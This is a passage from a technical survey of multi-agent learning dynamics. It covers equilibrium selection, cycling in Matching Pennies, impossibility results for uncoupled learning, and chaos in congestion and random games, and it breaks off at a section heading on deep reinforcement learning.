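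With the same f for everyone, this rule selects Stag in the Stag Hunt. In Chicken it selects something close to the mixed equilibrium, where both drivers expect about 4.67, because one driver gets only 2 in each of the other equilibria. When the functions differ, an agent can gain by being harder to satisfy. If the first driver's function is f(V) = V and the second driver's is f(V) = V + 10, the first driver is always more likely to explore, and the rule selects the equilibrium in which the first driver goes straight and gets 7.

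Wang and Wu apply the rule to Cournot competition, in which firms repeatedly choose how much to produce and higher total output lowers the price. Each firm bases its output on recent, slightly noisy public signals of what all firms produced. Longer memory never lowers the selected minimum value, because firms can always ignore the extra signals. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, the designer can choose learning parameters for which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than the least profitable firm does at the one-period equilibrium. If the firms are identical, each firm's profit can come as close as desired to the most it could earn if all firms produced the same amount.

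The proof uses a familiar punishment strategy. Although no firm tries to maximise joint profit, firms restrict output until a signal shows a deviation, produce the one-period equilibrium amounts for a fixed number of periods, and then cooperate again. Producing those amounts forever is also an equilibrium, but at least one firm earns less there and is therefore more likely to explore.

This shows that self-interested learning can favour collusion even when exploration never fades, but we can infer little from it about the pricing algorithms in the previous section. An ε-greedy Q-learner explores at the same rate whatever it earns. Wang and Wu's firms must also know how the market works, coordinate their epochs and repeatedly restart the game to collect data. With 100 possible signals, a firm that remembers three periods must learn what to do after a million different histories.

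Other designed rules select different outcomes. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player at a time revises its action, and actions with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. In a potential game, this rule selects the actions that maximize the potential as the noise vanishes. A second rule gives each agent a mood. Contented agents rarely change their action, discontented ones act at random, and high rewards make contentment more likely. This rule selects the combination of actions with the highest total reward, even if it is not an equilibrium. A third rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total reward.

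| Rule | Stag Hunt | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | Both Hare | Both defect | One goes straight, either driver |
| Highest total reward | Both Stag | Both cooperate | Both swerve |
| Best pure equilibrium | Both Stag | Both defect | One goes straight, either driver |
| Highest minimum payoff (Yang and Wu) | Both Stag | Both defect | Close to the mixed equilibrium |

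The guarantees for the two rules based on total reward require that each player's choice always affects the other's payoff, so they would apply to the stag hunt only if a hare hunter's payoff varied slightly with the partner's action.

Zhang and colleagues extended these rules to games with many states and a fixed number of steps. A critic estimates the value of each joint action in each state, and the agents apply the chosen rule in every state, treating those values as the payoffs of a one-shot game. Under standard conditions, the resulting policies inherit the rule's selection property.

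Log-linear learning is especially useful when all agents receive the same reward, because the potential is then the reward. In the three-action game from the first section, independent Q-learners settled on a reward of 4. Under log-linear learning, one agent occasionally tries the first action despite getting 0. The partner then has a strong reason to follow, and both receive 10. The revision needed to leave that outcome is much less likely. The method needs more information than ordinary Q-learning, since an agent has to compare the rewards of actions it did not take.

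### How long forgetting takes

These results describe the share of time agents spend at each equilibrium over an unlimited horizon, but agents can stay at one equilibrium for an extremely long time before moving to another. The next table gives the average time that the ten hunters stay at each equilibrium.

| Probability of a mistake | Periods until the group leaves Stag | Periods until the group leaves Hare |
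|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 2.7 million |
| 5% | 87 | 620 million |
| 1% | 8,800 | 230 trillion |

The prediction that the group will mostly play Hare in the long run is most accurate when mistakes are rare, which is also when the starting point affects play for longest. With one period per hour and mistakes 1% of the time, a group that starts at Stag will probably leave within a year or two, while a group that starts at Hare would stay there for about 26 billion years on average. The long-run prediction is therefore useful for a group that starts at the less stable equilibrium, if it can leave in a reasonable time. A group that starts at the more stable one will appear locked in.

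Meylahn and Schäfer's learners forget faster, but their runs of 200 million periods would still take nearly 23,000 years at one decision per hour, or more than six years at one per second. At low learning and exploration rates, even these runs were too short. Firms have good reason to keep exploration low, because every random price costs them money.

Observing many pairs at once does not shorten the time each pair needs to reach its long-run behavior. If a thousand pairs run for a month and each takes years to leave its first equilibrium, the share that cooperate reflects the basins in which they started. That share can differ greatly from the share of time a single pair would spend cooperating in the long run.

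## Cycling: learners that never settle

The ten hunters in the previous section leave an equilibrium only when several of them make mistakes at once. In some games, learners keep changing strategies even without mistakes, because each player's improvement gives the others a reason to change. Matching Pennies is the simplest example.

### Why gradient steps can rotate

A single learner that follows the gradient of its return always climbs the same function, so it can't cycle. When several learners train together, each climbs a different function. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi et al., 2019) points out that the learners' combined movement need not be the gradient of any single function, so they can cycle.

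With two players and two actions, this is easy to check. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of choosing their first action. If p′ and q′ are the slopes of a single function, a change in q must affect p′ exactly as much as a change in p affects q′, because both effects are the same second derivative. In the Stag Hunt, p′ = 4q − 3 and q′ = 4p − 3, so both effects are 4. In Matching Pennies, the row player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and the column player's is minus that amount, so gradient ascent gives

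p′ = 4(q − 0.5) and q′ = −4(p − 0.5).

The effects are 4 and −4, so no single function has these slopes.

In general, the effects form a matrix of derivatives J. Letcher and colleagues split it into a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Near an equilibrium, the symmetric part moves the learners towards or away from it, and the antisymmetric part rotates them around it. Potential games have no antisymmetric part, and Matching Pennies has no symmetric part. Most games have both. For example, if the two effects were 4 and −1, the symmetric part would have entries of 1.5 and the antisymmetric part entries of 2.5 and −2.5. The players would then follow an ellipse. The split applies only to the matrix at each point. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that one can't in general write the game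 itself as a potential game plus a purely rotating one.

Cycling also makes progress hard to measure. In Matching Pennies, each player's expected payoff rises and falls twice per cycle, so a rising reward is not evidence that the players are approaching equilibrium.

### Matching Pennies step by step

The distances from the mixed equilibrium are x = p − 0.5 and y = q − 0.5. In continuous time, the squared distance x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(4y) + 2y(−4x) = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. If they start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, they stay 0.1 away from it.

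Actual learners take steps of size h. If both move at the same time, x becomes x + 4hy and y becomes y − 4hx, so the squared distance x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + 16h² at every step. This happens because each step follows a line tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. With h = 0.01, the distance doubles in about 870 steps, or five and a half turns. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. It continues until the probabilities start hitting 0 or 1, after which the players keep going round near the largest circle that fits inside the square of possible policies.

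If the players instead take turns, so that the column player responds to the row player's new policy, x² + 4hxy + y² stays constant and their policies follow a nearly circular ellipse.

In optimistic updates, each player replaces its current slope g with 2g minus the previous slope, in effect guessing that the slope will change as much next time as it did last time. Each player then reacts to where its partner is heading, and the two spiral inwards.

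| Update (h = 0.01) | Squared distance per step | Distance after 870 steps, from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Multiplied by 1.0016 | 0.20 |
| Alternating | No trend | Between 0.099 and 0.101 |
| Optimistic | Multiplied by about 0.9984 | 0.05 |

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that optimistic methods converge to Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games. But the calculation above assumes that the players know their exact slopes. A player that sees only its partner's last move estimates its slope as either 2 or −2. At a distance of 0.1 from equilibrium, the noise in these estimates pushes the pair outwards about fifty times as strongly as optimism pulls it inwards. Both effects are proportional to h², so smaller steps don't help, but averaging many moves before each update does.

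### Recurrence

Learning rules other than gradient ascent can also cycle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules called follow the regularised leader. Each player adds up what each of its actions would have earned so far, then chooses the action probabilities that maximise the expected total minus a penalty for relying on one action. One choice of penalty gives replicator dynamics.

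Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. From almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they started infinitely often. The theorem applies in continuous time with exact payoffs, and it holds even if the two players use different penalties.

The proof combines two facts. First, learning preserves volume, measured in the differences between the actions' running totals, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the players from drifting to the edge. By a theorem Poincaré proved in 1890, a bounded motion that preserves volume must keep returning. For replicator dynamics in Matching Pennies, the constant quantity is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), so players who start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 follow a closed loop on which p swings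 between 0.9 and 0.1.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended the theorem to networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game. They also found that if no equilibrium of a two-player game uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. The players converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

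Cycling can stop if every player keeps exploring at a constant rate, as in the zero-sum network games that Leonardos and colleagues studied. In Matching Pennies, this exploration pulls each player's probability of playing heads towards one half, so the cycles gradually shrink.

### Average play and actual play

Many convergence results for zero-sum games concern the average of play over time, not play itself. They rest on regret, which is how much more a player's best single action would have earned on average than the player did. Under the rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied, regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, whatever the other players do. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average policies are close to equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, p averages one half over each cycle but never settles there. Last-iterate convergence means that the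 policies themselves converge.

When learning agents cycle, either their average behavior or their behavior at a given moment can matter to the people who deal with them. If two pricing programs cycle between high and low prices, a customer who buys every day pays roughly the average price, but a customer who buys once pays that day's price. The average is also a poor measure of lasting harm, because a small competitor that goes bankrupt while prices are low does not come back when they rise.

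A designer who trains agents in private can deploy the average policy, as users of CFR+ do in poker. Agents that keep learning after deployment act on their current policies, which may be easy to exploit. On the largest circle in Matching Pennies, for example, the row player chooses heads with probability 1 at one point in each lap. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) notes that moves in a cycle stay correlated over time, so an opponent could learn to predict them.

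Outside zero-sum games, average policies can misrepresent even the average outcome. Suppose two players in the Stag Hunt hunt the stag together half the time and both hunt hares the other half. They earn 3.5 on average. If they instead followed their average policies, each independently hunting the stag half the time, they would earn only 2.5.

In general games, low regret guarantees only that the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. This is a weak requirement. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) discusses an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which players have no regret while using only actions that are worse than some alternative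 whatever their opponents do.

Averages can also fail to converge. In fictitious play, each player plays the best reply to the average of its opponent's past moves. Pangallo and colleagues recount that Shapley found a game similar to Rock-Paper-Scissors in which fictitious play goes through cycles of exponentially increasing length. The averages don't converge because each new cycle is long enough to shift them again.

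### What no learning rule can guarantee

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled learning rule is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, a player's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learners are uncoupled because they learn only from their own rewards.

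One of their proofs uses a game with three players in a ring. Each player has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability one half.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. In the new equilibrium, player 1 has a slightly different probability y, and the other two still have one half.
2. A rule that converges must keep player 1 still at the new equilibrium. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also keep it still at these strategies in the original game.
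3. In the original game, then, player 1 does not correct a small drift in its own probability while the others stay at one half. The same argument applies to the other two players, so every entry on the diagonal of J is zero.
4. For the equilibrium to be stable, all the eigenvalues of J must have negative real parts. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero.

The theorem assumes a smooth, deterministic rule in continuous time that depends only on current strategies, and it requires stability in the sense of step 4. It does not assume that players try to raise their payoffs, so the obstacle is missing information rather than a lack of rationality.

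In two-player zero-sum games, each player can infer the other's payoffs from its own, so optimistic updates can succeed without contradicting the theorem. Letcher and colleagues designed a correction that counteracts rotation in general games, and learners using it converge to stable points if they start nearby. But the correction uses the derivatives of the other players' payoffs, so it is not uncoupled.

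Learners can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even when they know everyone's payoffs. Milionis and colleagues proved in 2023 that in some games, no continuous, deterministic, memoryless rule that stays put at every Nash equilibrium can converge to equilibrium from every starting point. Their proof uses a game with two players and three actions each, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. A convergent rule would have to continuously shrink the whole strategy space, which has no hole, into a thin band around the loop, which has one, and this is topologically impossible.

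Under this theorem's strict definition, a learning rule converges only if some quantity falls along every path outside the equilibria and stays constant within each connected set of equilibria. Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that fails this test even though it has paths that leave one equilibrium on the loop and end at another. Arbitrarily small disturbances could then carry the players around the loop indefinitely.

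Games with a loop of equilibria are exceptional, because almost any small change in payoffs breaks the loop into separate points. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges by computing an equilibrium in advance and moving the players straight towards it. But computing an equilibrium is generally believed to take exponential time in the worst case, and independent learners lack the necessary information anyway. Settling for approximate equilibria does not fully avoid the problem. If every approximate equilibrium must be a resting point, then for every game in a region around the original one, no rule of this kind converges to them. Milionis and colleagues obtained this result in an earlier version of their paper, for errors of up to about 0.09 with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1.

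Neither theorem rules out random search. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember two periods can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. For example, each player could repeat its action if nobody changed in the last two periods and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. In a game with two actions per player and one pure equilibrium, this would take roughly a million periods with ten players and a trillion with twenty. If there are several equilibria, which one the players find depends on chance.

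*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) applies a similar idea to Markov games in which all players have symmetric roles. Each agent keeps its policy if it is close enough to a best response and otherwise tries others, sometimes at random. The agents reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability without ever seeing each other's actions.

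A less ambitious aim is to predict which actions players will keep using. Boone and Mertikopoulos consider sets of actions, one for each player, such that any player who moves outside its own set does worse. They proved that regularised learning is drawn to such sets when it starts nearby, even if players observe only their own payoffs. In Matching Pennies the smallest such set contains every action, so the result rules out nothing, but it can rule out many outcomes in larger games.

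### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Pangallo and colleagues classified two-player, two-action games by how a broad family of learning rules behaves in them. Fast learners cycle or behave chaotically in games like Matching Pennies, where the best responses form a cycle. They settle in the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can introduce cycles because it adds strategies. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) studies two players who choose among three strategies for a ten-round game. The model subtracts a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff because that strategy is more complicated. The table gives the average payoff per round.

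| Own strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

When the partner mostly plays tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns slightly more because it avoids the payoff penalty for playing tit-for-tat. Once the partner always cooperates, defecting earns the most. Mutual defection is the only strict equilibrium, but against a partner who mixes only defection and tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat earns more than defection if the partner uses it more than about 10% of the time.

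Galla's players keep a running score for each strategy and choose those with higher scores more often. They also forget, reducing old scores by a fixed fraction at each update, which keeps every strategy in occasional use. With exact information about the partner and very little forgetting, the players settle close to mutual defection. With somewhat more forgetting, defection remains stable, but a cycle through all three strategies also appears, and the starting point determines which of the two the players reach. With still more forgetting, a stable, fairly cooperative mixture of strategies replaces the cycle, and the players spiral into it.

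In that last case, Galla found that noise could keep the players cycling. When they updated after only ten observations of each other, sampling errors repeatedly pushed them away from the stable mixture, and they spiralled back each time. The swings were regular enough for Galla to predict their typical frequency. The size of the swings was proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations per update.

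A graph of cooperation over time could look similar if the players were switching between two equilibria, as in the previous section. An experimenter can tell cycling from switching by increasing N.

| Cause of the swings | Effect of 100 times as many observations per update |
|---|---|
| A true cycle | The swings stay about the same size |
| Noise around one stable mixture | The swings shrink to about a tenth |
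| Noise-driven switching between two equilibria | The swings stay about the same size but become much rarer |

Averaging over runs would hide the cycles, because the runs are at different points in the cycle at any given time. The average of 100 of Galla's noisy runs closely followed the noise-free path towards the stable mixture, although individual runs kept swinging between cooperation and defection.

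## Chaos in learning dynamics

Unlike a cycle, which can be predicted after one full period, chaotic learning dynamics never repeat, even when the learning rule is deterministic. Tiny differences in starting point grow until the paths are unrelated.

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast these differences grow. If two copies of a system start a very small distance d apart, they are roughly d e^(λt) apart after t rounds. If λ is positive and the system stays within fixed limits, its behaviour is usually chaotic. For a rule with a single variable, λ is the average of ln |f′(x)| along the path, where f gives the next value of x.

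Hunters who start close to the separatrix of the Stag Hunt are also sensitive to small changes. Under gradient ascent, their distance from the line p + q = 1.5 grows like e^(4t) until they reach an equilibrium, where other pairs that started on the same side also end up. In a chaotic regime, small changes have lasting effects wherever the learners start. One can predict where the hunters will end up from which side of the line they start on, but predicting each further round of a chaotic path requires a more accurate measurement of the start.

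### Two roads

In the simplest well-studied example, many drivers choose between two roads every day. If a share x of them takes road 1, the delay is (1 − b)Nx on road 1 and bN(1 − x) on road 2, where N is the amount of traffic. The delays are equal at x = b, which is the equilibrium and also the split with the lowest average delay. This is a potential game, so in continuous time the drivers would settle at this split.

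In practice they adjust in steps. Under multiplicative weights, a step-by-step version of replicator dynamics, drivers reduce the weight of each road exponentially according to its delay. The next day's share is

x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b))),

where a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)) and ε is the learning rate. More traffic and faster learning both increase a.

Near the equilibrium, a small error d becomes (1 − ab(1 − b))d the next day. Errors shrink only if ab(1 − b) is below 2. At b = 0.6, the limit is a ≈ 8.3, which corresponds to N = 79 when ε = 0.1. With the same b and a = 10, an error of 0.01 becomes −0.014, because the drivers overreact to yesterday's delays. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) proves that whenever the equilibrium attracts nearby shares, it attracts every share strictly between 0 and 1.

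The next table follows from the formula for b = 0.6.

| Value of a | Behaviour of the share on road 1 |
|---|---|
| Below 8.3 | Settles at 0.6 |
| 8.3 to 13.7 | Alternates between two values, such as 0.9 and 0.3 at a ≈ 10.1 |
| 13.7 to 20.4 | Cycles through four values |
| 27 | Can repeat every three days: 0.757, 0.043, 0.99999 |
| 35 | Irregular |

The three-day cycle matters because Li and Yorke proved that a one-variable rule with such a cycle is chaotic in a particular sense. There are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and move apart again, infinitely often. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) proves that, for every b except one half, this kind of chaos appears when there is enough traffic.

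Li–Yorke chaos does not make every path unpredictable, however. At a = 27, drivers who start near the three-day cycle converge to it. But at a = 35, two runs that start 0.001 apart soon follow unrelated paths.

| Day | Share on road 1, starting at 0.800 | Share on road 1, starting at 0.801 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| 6 | 0.854 | 0.865 |
| 9 | 0.463 | 0.390 |
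| 13 | 0.116 | 0.478 |
| 15 | 0.715 | 0.000 |

The Lyapunov exponent estimated from the first run is about 0.43 per day, so measuring the initial share ten times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about five days.

### Why the average looks like equilibrium

The daily share is unpredictable, but its long-run average is exactly b. Each day the log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), change by −a(x − b), so over n days they change by −a times the sum of the differences x − b. The log odds stay within fixed limits because a very high share causes a fall and a very low one causes a rise. The average difference is the total change divided by −an, so it shrinks to zero as n grows. Over the first 15 days, the runs in the table average 0.601 and 0.620.

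Someone who recorded only average traffic would conclude that the drivers had learned the equilibrium. But their average delay is higher, because crowding hurts more on bad days than it helps on good ones. The average delay per driver on a given day is

N [b(1 − b) + (x − b)²].

The first term is the delay at equilibrium, so the extra delay in the long run is N times the variance of x. In the first run, this raises the average delay by about three quarters. *The route to chaos in routing games* proves that as the population grows, the average delay approaches its worst possible value from almost every starting point. With very heavy traffic, nearly everyone takes the same road on any given day, which doubles the delay. The price of anarchy in this game is 1, which would normally suggest that selfish driving adds no delay.

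The basic model assumes that all drivers learn at the same rate and start with the same probabilities. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) let both vary between drivers. If the roads differ, fast enough learning still leads to chaos. The population's average share still converges to b, but an individual driver's average may not.

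Mixed populations also have many equilibria. If half the drivers choose road 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the two roads have equal delays, just as they do when everyone uses 0.6. When such a population settles, its starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches. The same model produces path dependence when learning is slow and chaos when it is fast.

### How common chaos is

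In continuous time, a smooth learning rule needs at least three variables to be chaotic. Two players with two actions each have only two variables, so their learning can settle or cycle but can't be chaotic. Two-player Rock-Paper-Scissors has four. *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* recounts that Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied reinforcement learners in this game and found that the learners' paths could be simple or complex depending on the starting point, and that the zero-sum version was chaotic.

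This chaos is less harmful than the drivers'. Bielawski and colleagues point out that each path in the zero-sum game keeps returning close to its start, and that both players still earn their equilibrium payoff on average. The drivers do worse than at equilibrium even though their interests are closely aligned.

To test whether such examples are exceptional, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 actions per player. The correlation Γ between the players' payoffs ranged from −1, where the game is zero-sum, to positive values, where the players have interests in common.

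Galla and Farmer's players score their actions, as in Galla's model of cooperation and defection in the previous section. Each score Q loses a fraction α per round, so players gradually forget past payoffs. They choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), so a higher β makes them respond more strongly to differences in score. Galla and Farmer set β at 0.01, varied α and Γ, and simulated at least ten games for each combination.

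Players with short memories in nearly zero-sum games settled on stable strategies. Players with long memories whose payoffs were less strongly opposed often followed cycles or chaotic paths. In one chaotic example, a player used some actions often for a while and then almost never, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷². Total payoffs alternated between periods of small changes and bursts of large ones, a pattern also common in financial markets.

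Galla and Farmer also calculated the dimension of the chaotic paths, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe the learners' state. An opponent can predict the next moves from similar moments in the past if the dimension is low, but such moments are too rare if it is high. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past play. The conjecture doesn't cover an opponent who knows the payoffs and the learning rule, and who could at least simulate the next few rounds.

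Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to more players. They simulated games with two players and 50 actions each, three players and 12 actions, four players and 6 actions, and five players and 4 actions. For each combination of settings, they started runs from 500 random points and checked whether they all reached the same stable point. Because larger games need too much memory to simulate, they also calculated the boundary of the region of settings where they do, for an unlimited number of actions.

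When payoffs are uncorrelated, learning reaches a single stable point only if α/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e ≈ 2.718. The table shows the corresponding maximum half-life of memory for β = 0.05, the value used in their simulations. The half-life is the number of rounds after which a past payoff counts half as much.

| Players | α/β must exceed | Half-life of memory must be below |
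|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 8.1 rounds |
| 3 | 2.33 | 5.6 rounds |
| 5 | 3.30 | 3.8 rounds |
| 10 | 4.95 | 2.4 rounds |

On the other side of the boundary, Sanders and colleagues mostly found chaos when payoffs were negatively correlated. When payoffs were positively correlated, they found many stable points, and where the players started determined which one they reached. Competition thus makes chaos more likely, while common interests make equilibrium selection the main problem. Two-player zero-sum games are chaotic only in the limit as α/β approaches zero, but those with three or more players are chaotic over a range of α/β values.

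The calculated boundary assumes an unlimited number of actions. It matches the simulations well for two players with 50 actions each, and less well for five players with four each. A more basic limitation is that the payoffs are random draws, independent except for the correlation between players. In a pricing game, by contrast, a firm earns similar amounts by charging 10.00 or 10.01, and both firms' payoffs follow from the same demand. The studies therefore show that chaos is common among games without such structure, but not how likely it is in a particular market.

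### Clouds of starting points that expand

Cheung and Piliouras used a different argument, which covers whole classes of games. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) explains this argument and extends it to more games. The proof follows a small set of possible values for the actions' running totals, rather than a single starting point. If the set's volume grows exponentially, its width must too, so some pairs of nearby points separate exponentially.

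In Matching Pennies, the calculation is short. Let u be the row player's total for heads minus its total for tails, and v the same difference for the column player. In one round with step size ε, u changes by 2ε(2q − 1) and v by −2ε(2p − 1), where p and q are the probabilities of heads. The area of a small cloud in u and v is therefore multiplied by

1 + 16ε² p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

With ε = 0.1 and both players near one half, the area grows by 1% per round and doubles in about 70 rounds. The growth per round is proportional to ε² and the number of rounds per unit of time is proportional to 1/ε, so the growth per unit of time is proportional to ε. This growth disappears in continuous time, as ε goes to zero, which agrees with the volume-preserving motion in the previous section.

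Cheung and Piliouras proved that such expansion occurs in all non-trivial two-player zero-sum games. Cheung and Tao split any two-player game with payoffs A and B into a zero-sum part, in which the players receive (A − B)/2 and (B − A)/2, and a coordination part, in which both receive (A + B)/2. The zero-sum part expands volume, the coordination part contracts it, and the net effect is the sum of the two. If the zero-sum part is sufficiently stronger, the whole game expands volume wherever every action has at least some minimum probability.

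When each player has two actions, the volume grows if the two cross-effects introduced in the section on cycling have opposite signs, as in Matching Pennies. It shrinks if they have the same sign, as in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

If the zero-sum part of a game clearly dominates, it still does after small changes to the payoffs, so such changes don't remove the chaos. The games that Cheung and Tao cover therefore have positive measure. A game with randomly drawn payoffs has a positive probability of being one of them, but positive measure alone doesn't determine how large that probability is.

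The kind of chaos in these theorems is weaker than what the drivers experience. The definition requires only that nearby totals separate exponentially while they remain in a given region, and a regular outward spiral also satisfies it. Totals can also keep growing apart with little effect on behaviour. For example, a player almost always plays heads whether the total for heads is 20 or 30 higher than the total for tails.

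Optimistic updates reverse the sign of the volume change, contracting volume in zero-sum games and expanding it in coordination games. The correction that stops cycling in Matching Pennies can therefore increase sensitivity to initial conditions in a Stag Hunt.

### Games that can produce almost any behaviour

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that replicator dynamics can approximate any smooth system whose states can be mapped smoothly onto a set of probabilities. For any such system, length of time and margin of error, there is a game in which replicator dynamics follows the system within that margin for that long. A classification of games by the learning behaviour they produce would therefore have to include almost every kind of behaviour.

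The proof constructs the payoffs:

1. Approximate the target system with polynomials.
2. Rewrite the polynomials as equations for competing biological populations, in which each population grows at a rate that depends on the sizes of the others.
3. Add extra populations until every growth rate is a simple weighted sum of population sizes.
4. Convert the populations into the shares of a mixed strategy. The weights then become the payoffs.

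For example, Andrade and colleagues built a game with 11 actions that exactly reproduces the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable weather model. The players' regret falls to zero even though their strategies move chaotically, so low regret is not evidence of orderly behaviour.

The theorem shows what can happen without establishing how likely it is. It requires specially constructed payoffs and possibly many actions, and it uses the standard evolutionary setting in which both players have the same payoff matrix and start with identical strategies. Still, it rules out a general theory of learning in games that is simpler than the theory of dynamical systems as a whole, so useful predictions must come from restricting the games or the learning rules.

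### Smaller steps and different rules

For the drivers, a lower learning rate is enough to restore convergence, but the safe rate depends on the amount of traffic. At b = 0.6, a rate of 0.1 is safe for N below 79, while N = 790 requires a rate of about 0.01. Learning that is stable on quiet roads could therefore become unstable as traffic grows, even if the drivers don't change how they learn. A learning rate that keeps shrinking towards zero eventually becomes safe for any fixed amount of traffic, but the drivers then respond more and more slowly to changes in the roads.

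The form of the learning rule matters as much as the step size. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) compared three rules that all become replicator dynamics when the steps are very small. With large steps, the rules behave very differently in the same two-action congestion games.

| Rule | Behaviour with large steps |
|---|---|
| Reproduction: each action's share grows in proportion to 1 + δ × payoff | Always converges |
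| Imitation: players copy others who earn more | Converges, becomes unstable or becomes chaotic, depending on the equilibrium |
| Exponential weights: each action's share grows in proportion to e^(δ × payoff) | Always unstable, and chaotic unless the game is symmetric |

The reproduction rule and exponential weights behave differently because exponential weights can react much more strongly to payoffs. Suppose two actions have payoffs of 2 and 1. The reproduction rule at most doubles the odds of the better action in one step, however large δ is. Exponential weights multiplies them by e^δ, which is about 22,000 at δ = 10. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) shows that chaos is also widespread under imitation. For every game of this type, a slightly modified imitation rule can be constructed that becomes chaotic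 when the steps are long enough.

### Forgetting and adaptive learning rates

Bielawski and colleagues (2022) model drivers who multiply the weight of past delays by 1 − σ each day. More forgetting makes the equilibrium unstable at a lower value of a, but it also makes the behaviour that follows simpler. For very large a, almost all paths end up alternating between two values if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and chaos appears if b lies outside this range. At b = 0.6, drivers who forget more than a third of the past each day avoid chaos, although they still switch roads together every day.

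Adaptive learning rates are a common remedy for unstable training. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) proved that Li–Yorke chaos persists when drivers choosing between the two roads use such rates. The drivers take smaller steps when one road has clearly been better on average, and larger steps when the two have been about equal.

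The earlier argument about averages explains why this remedy doesn't help. Even when the dynamics are chaotic, the average difference in delay, weighted by the learning rate, shrinks to zero. The drivers therefore treat the two roads as equally good and raise their learning rate towards its maximum. A rule that responded to the size of the daily swings might do better, but the theorem does not cover it.

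### How much exploration is enough

In the zero-sum networks that Leonardos and colleagues studied, constant exploration by every agent also rules out chaos. Their proof uses a measure of distance from the equilibrium that always decreases over time, for any positive exploration rate and any number of agents. If some agents don't explore, cycles can remain.

This differs from the random-game results, where more players need more forgetting. Both sets of results concern the same quantity, because in continuous time the ratio α/β in the random-game studies has the same role as the exploration rate T in smooth Q-learning. The results differ because the games have different payoff structures. In Leonardos and colleagues' networks, an agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate games with each neighbour. In the games that Sanders and colleagues generated, it depends on the combination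 of everyone's actions, and even zero-sum games then need substantial exploration. With two players, the payoff structures are the same and the results agree.

Agents that explore a lot choose almost at random, so the single point they reach can be far from any Nash equilibrium. The guarantee holds in continuous time, but with large steps, forgetful drivers can still overreact, even though forgetting pulls them towards an even split much as exploration does.

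### Stylised rules and deep reinforcement learning

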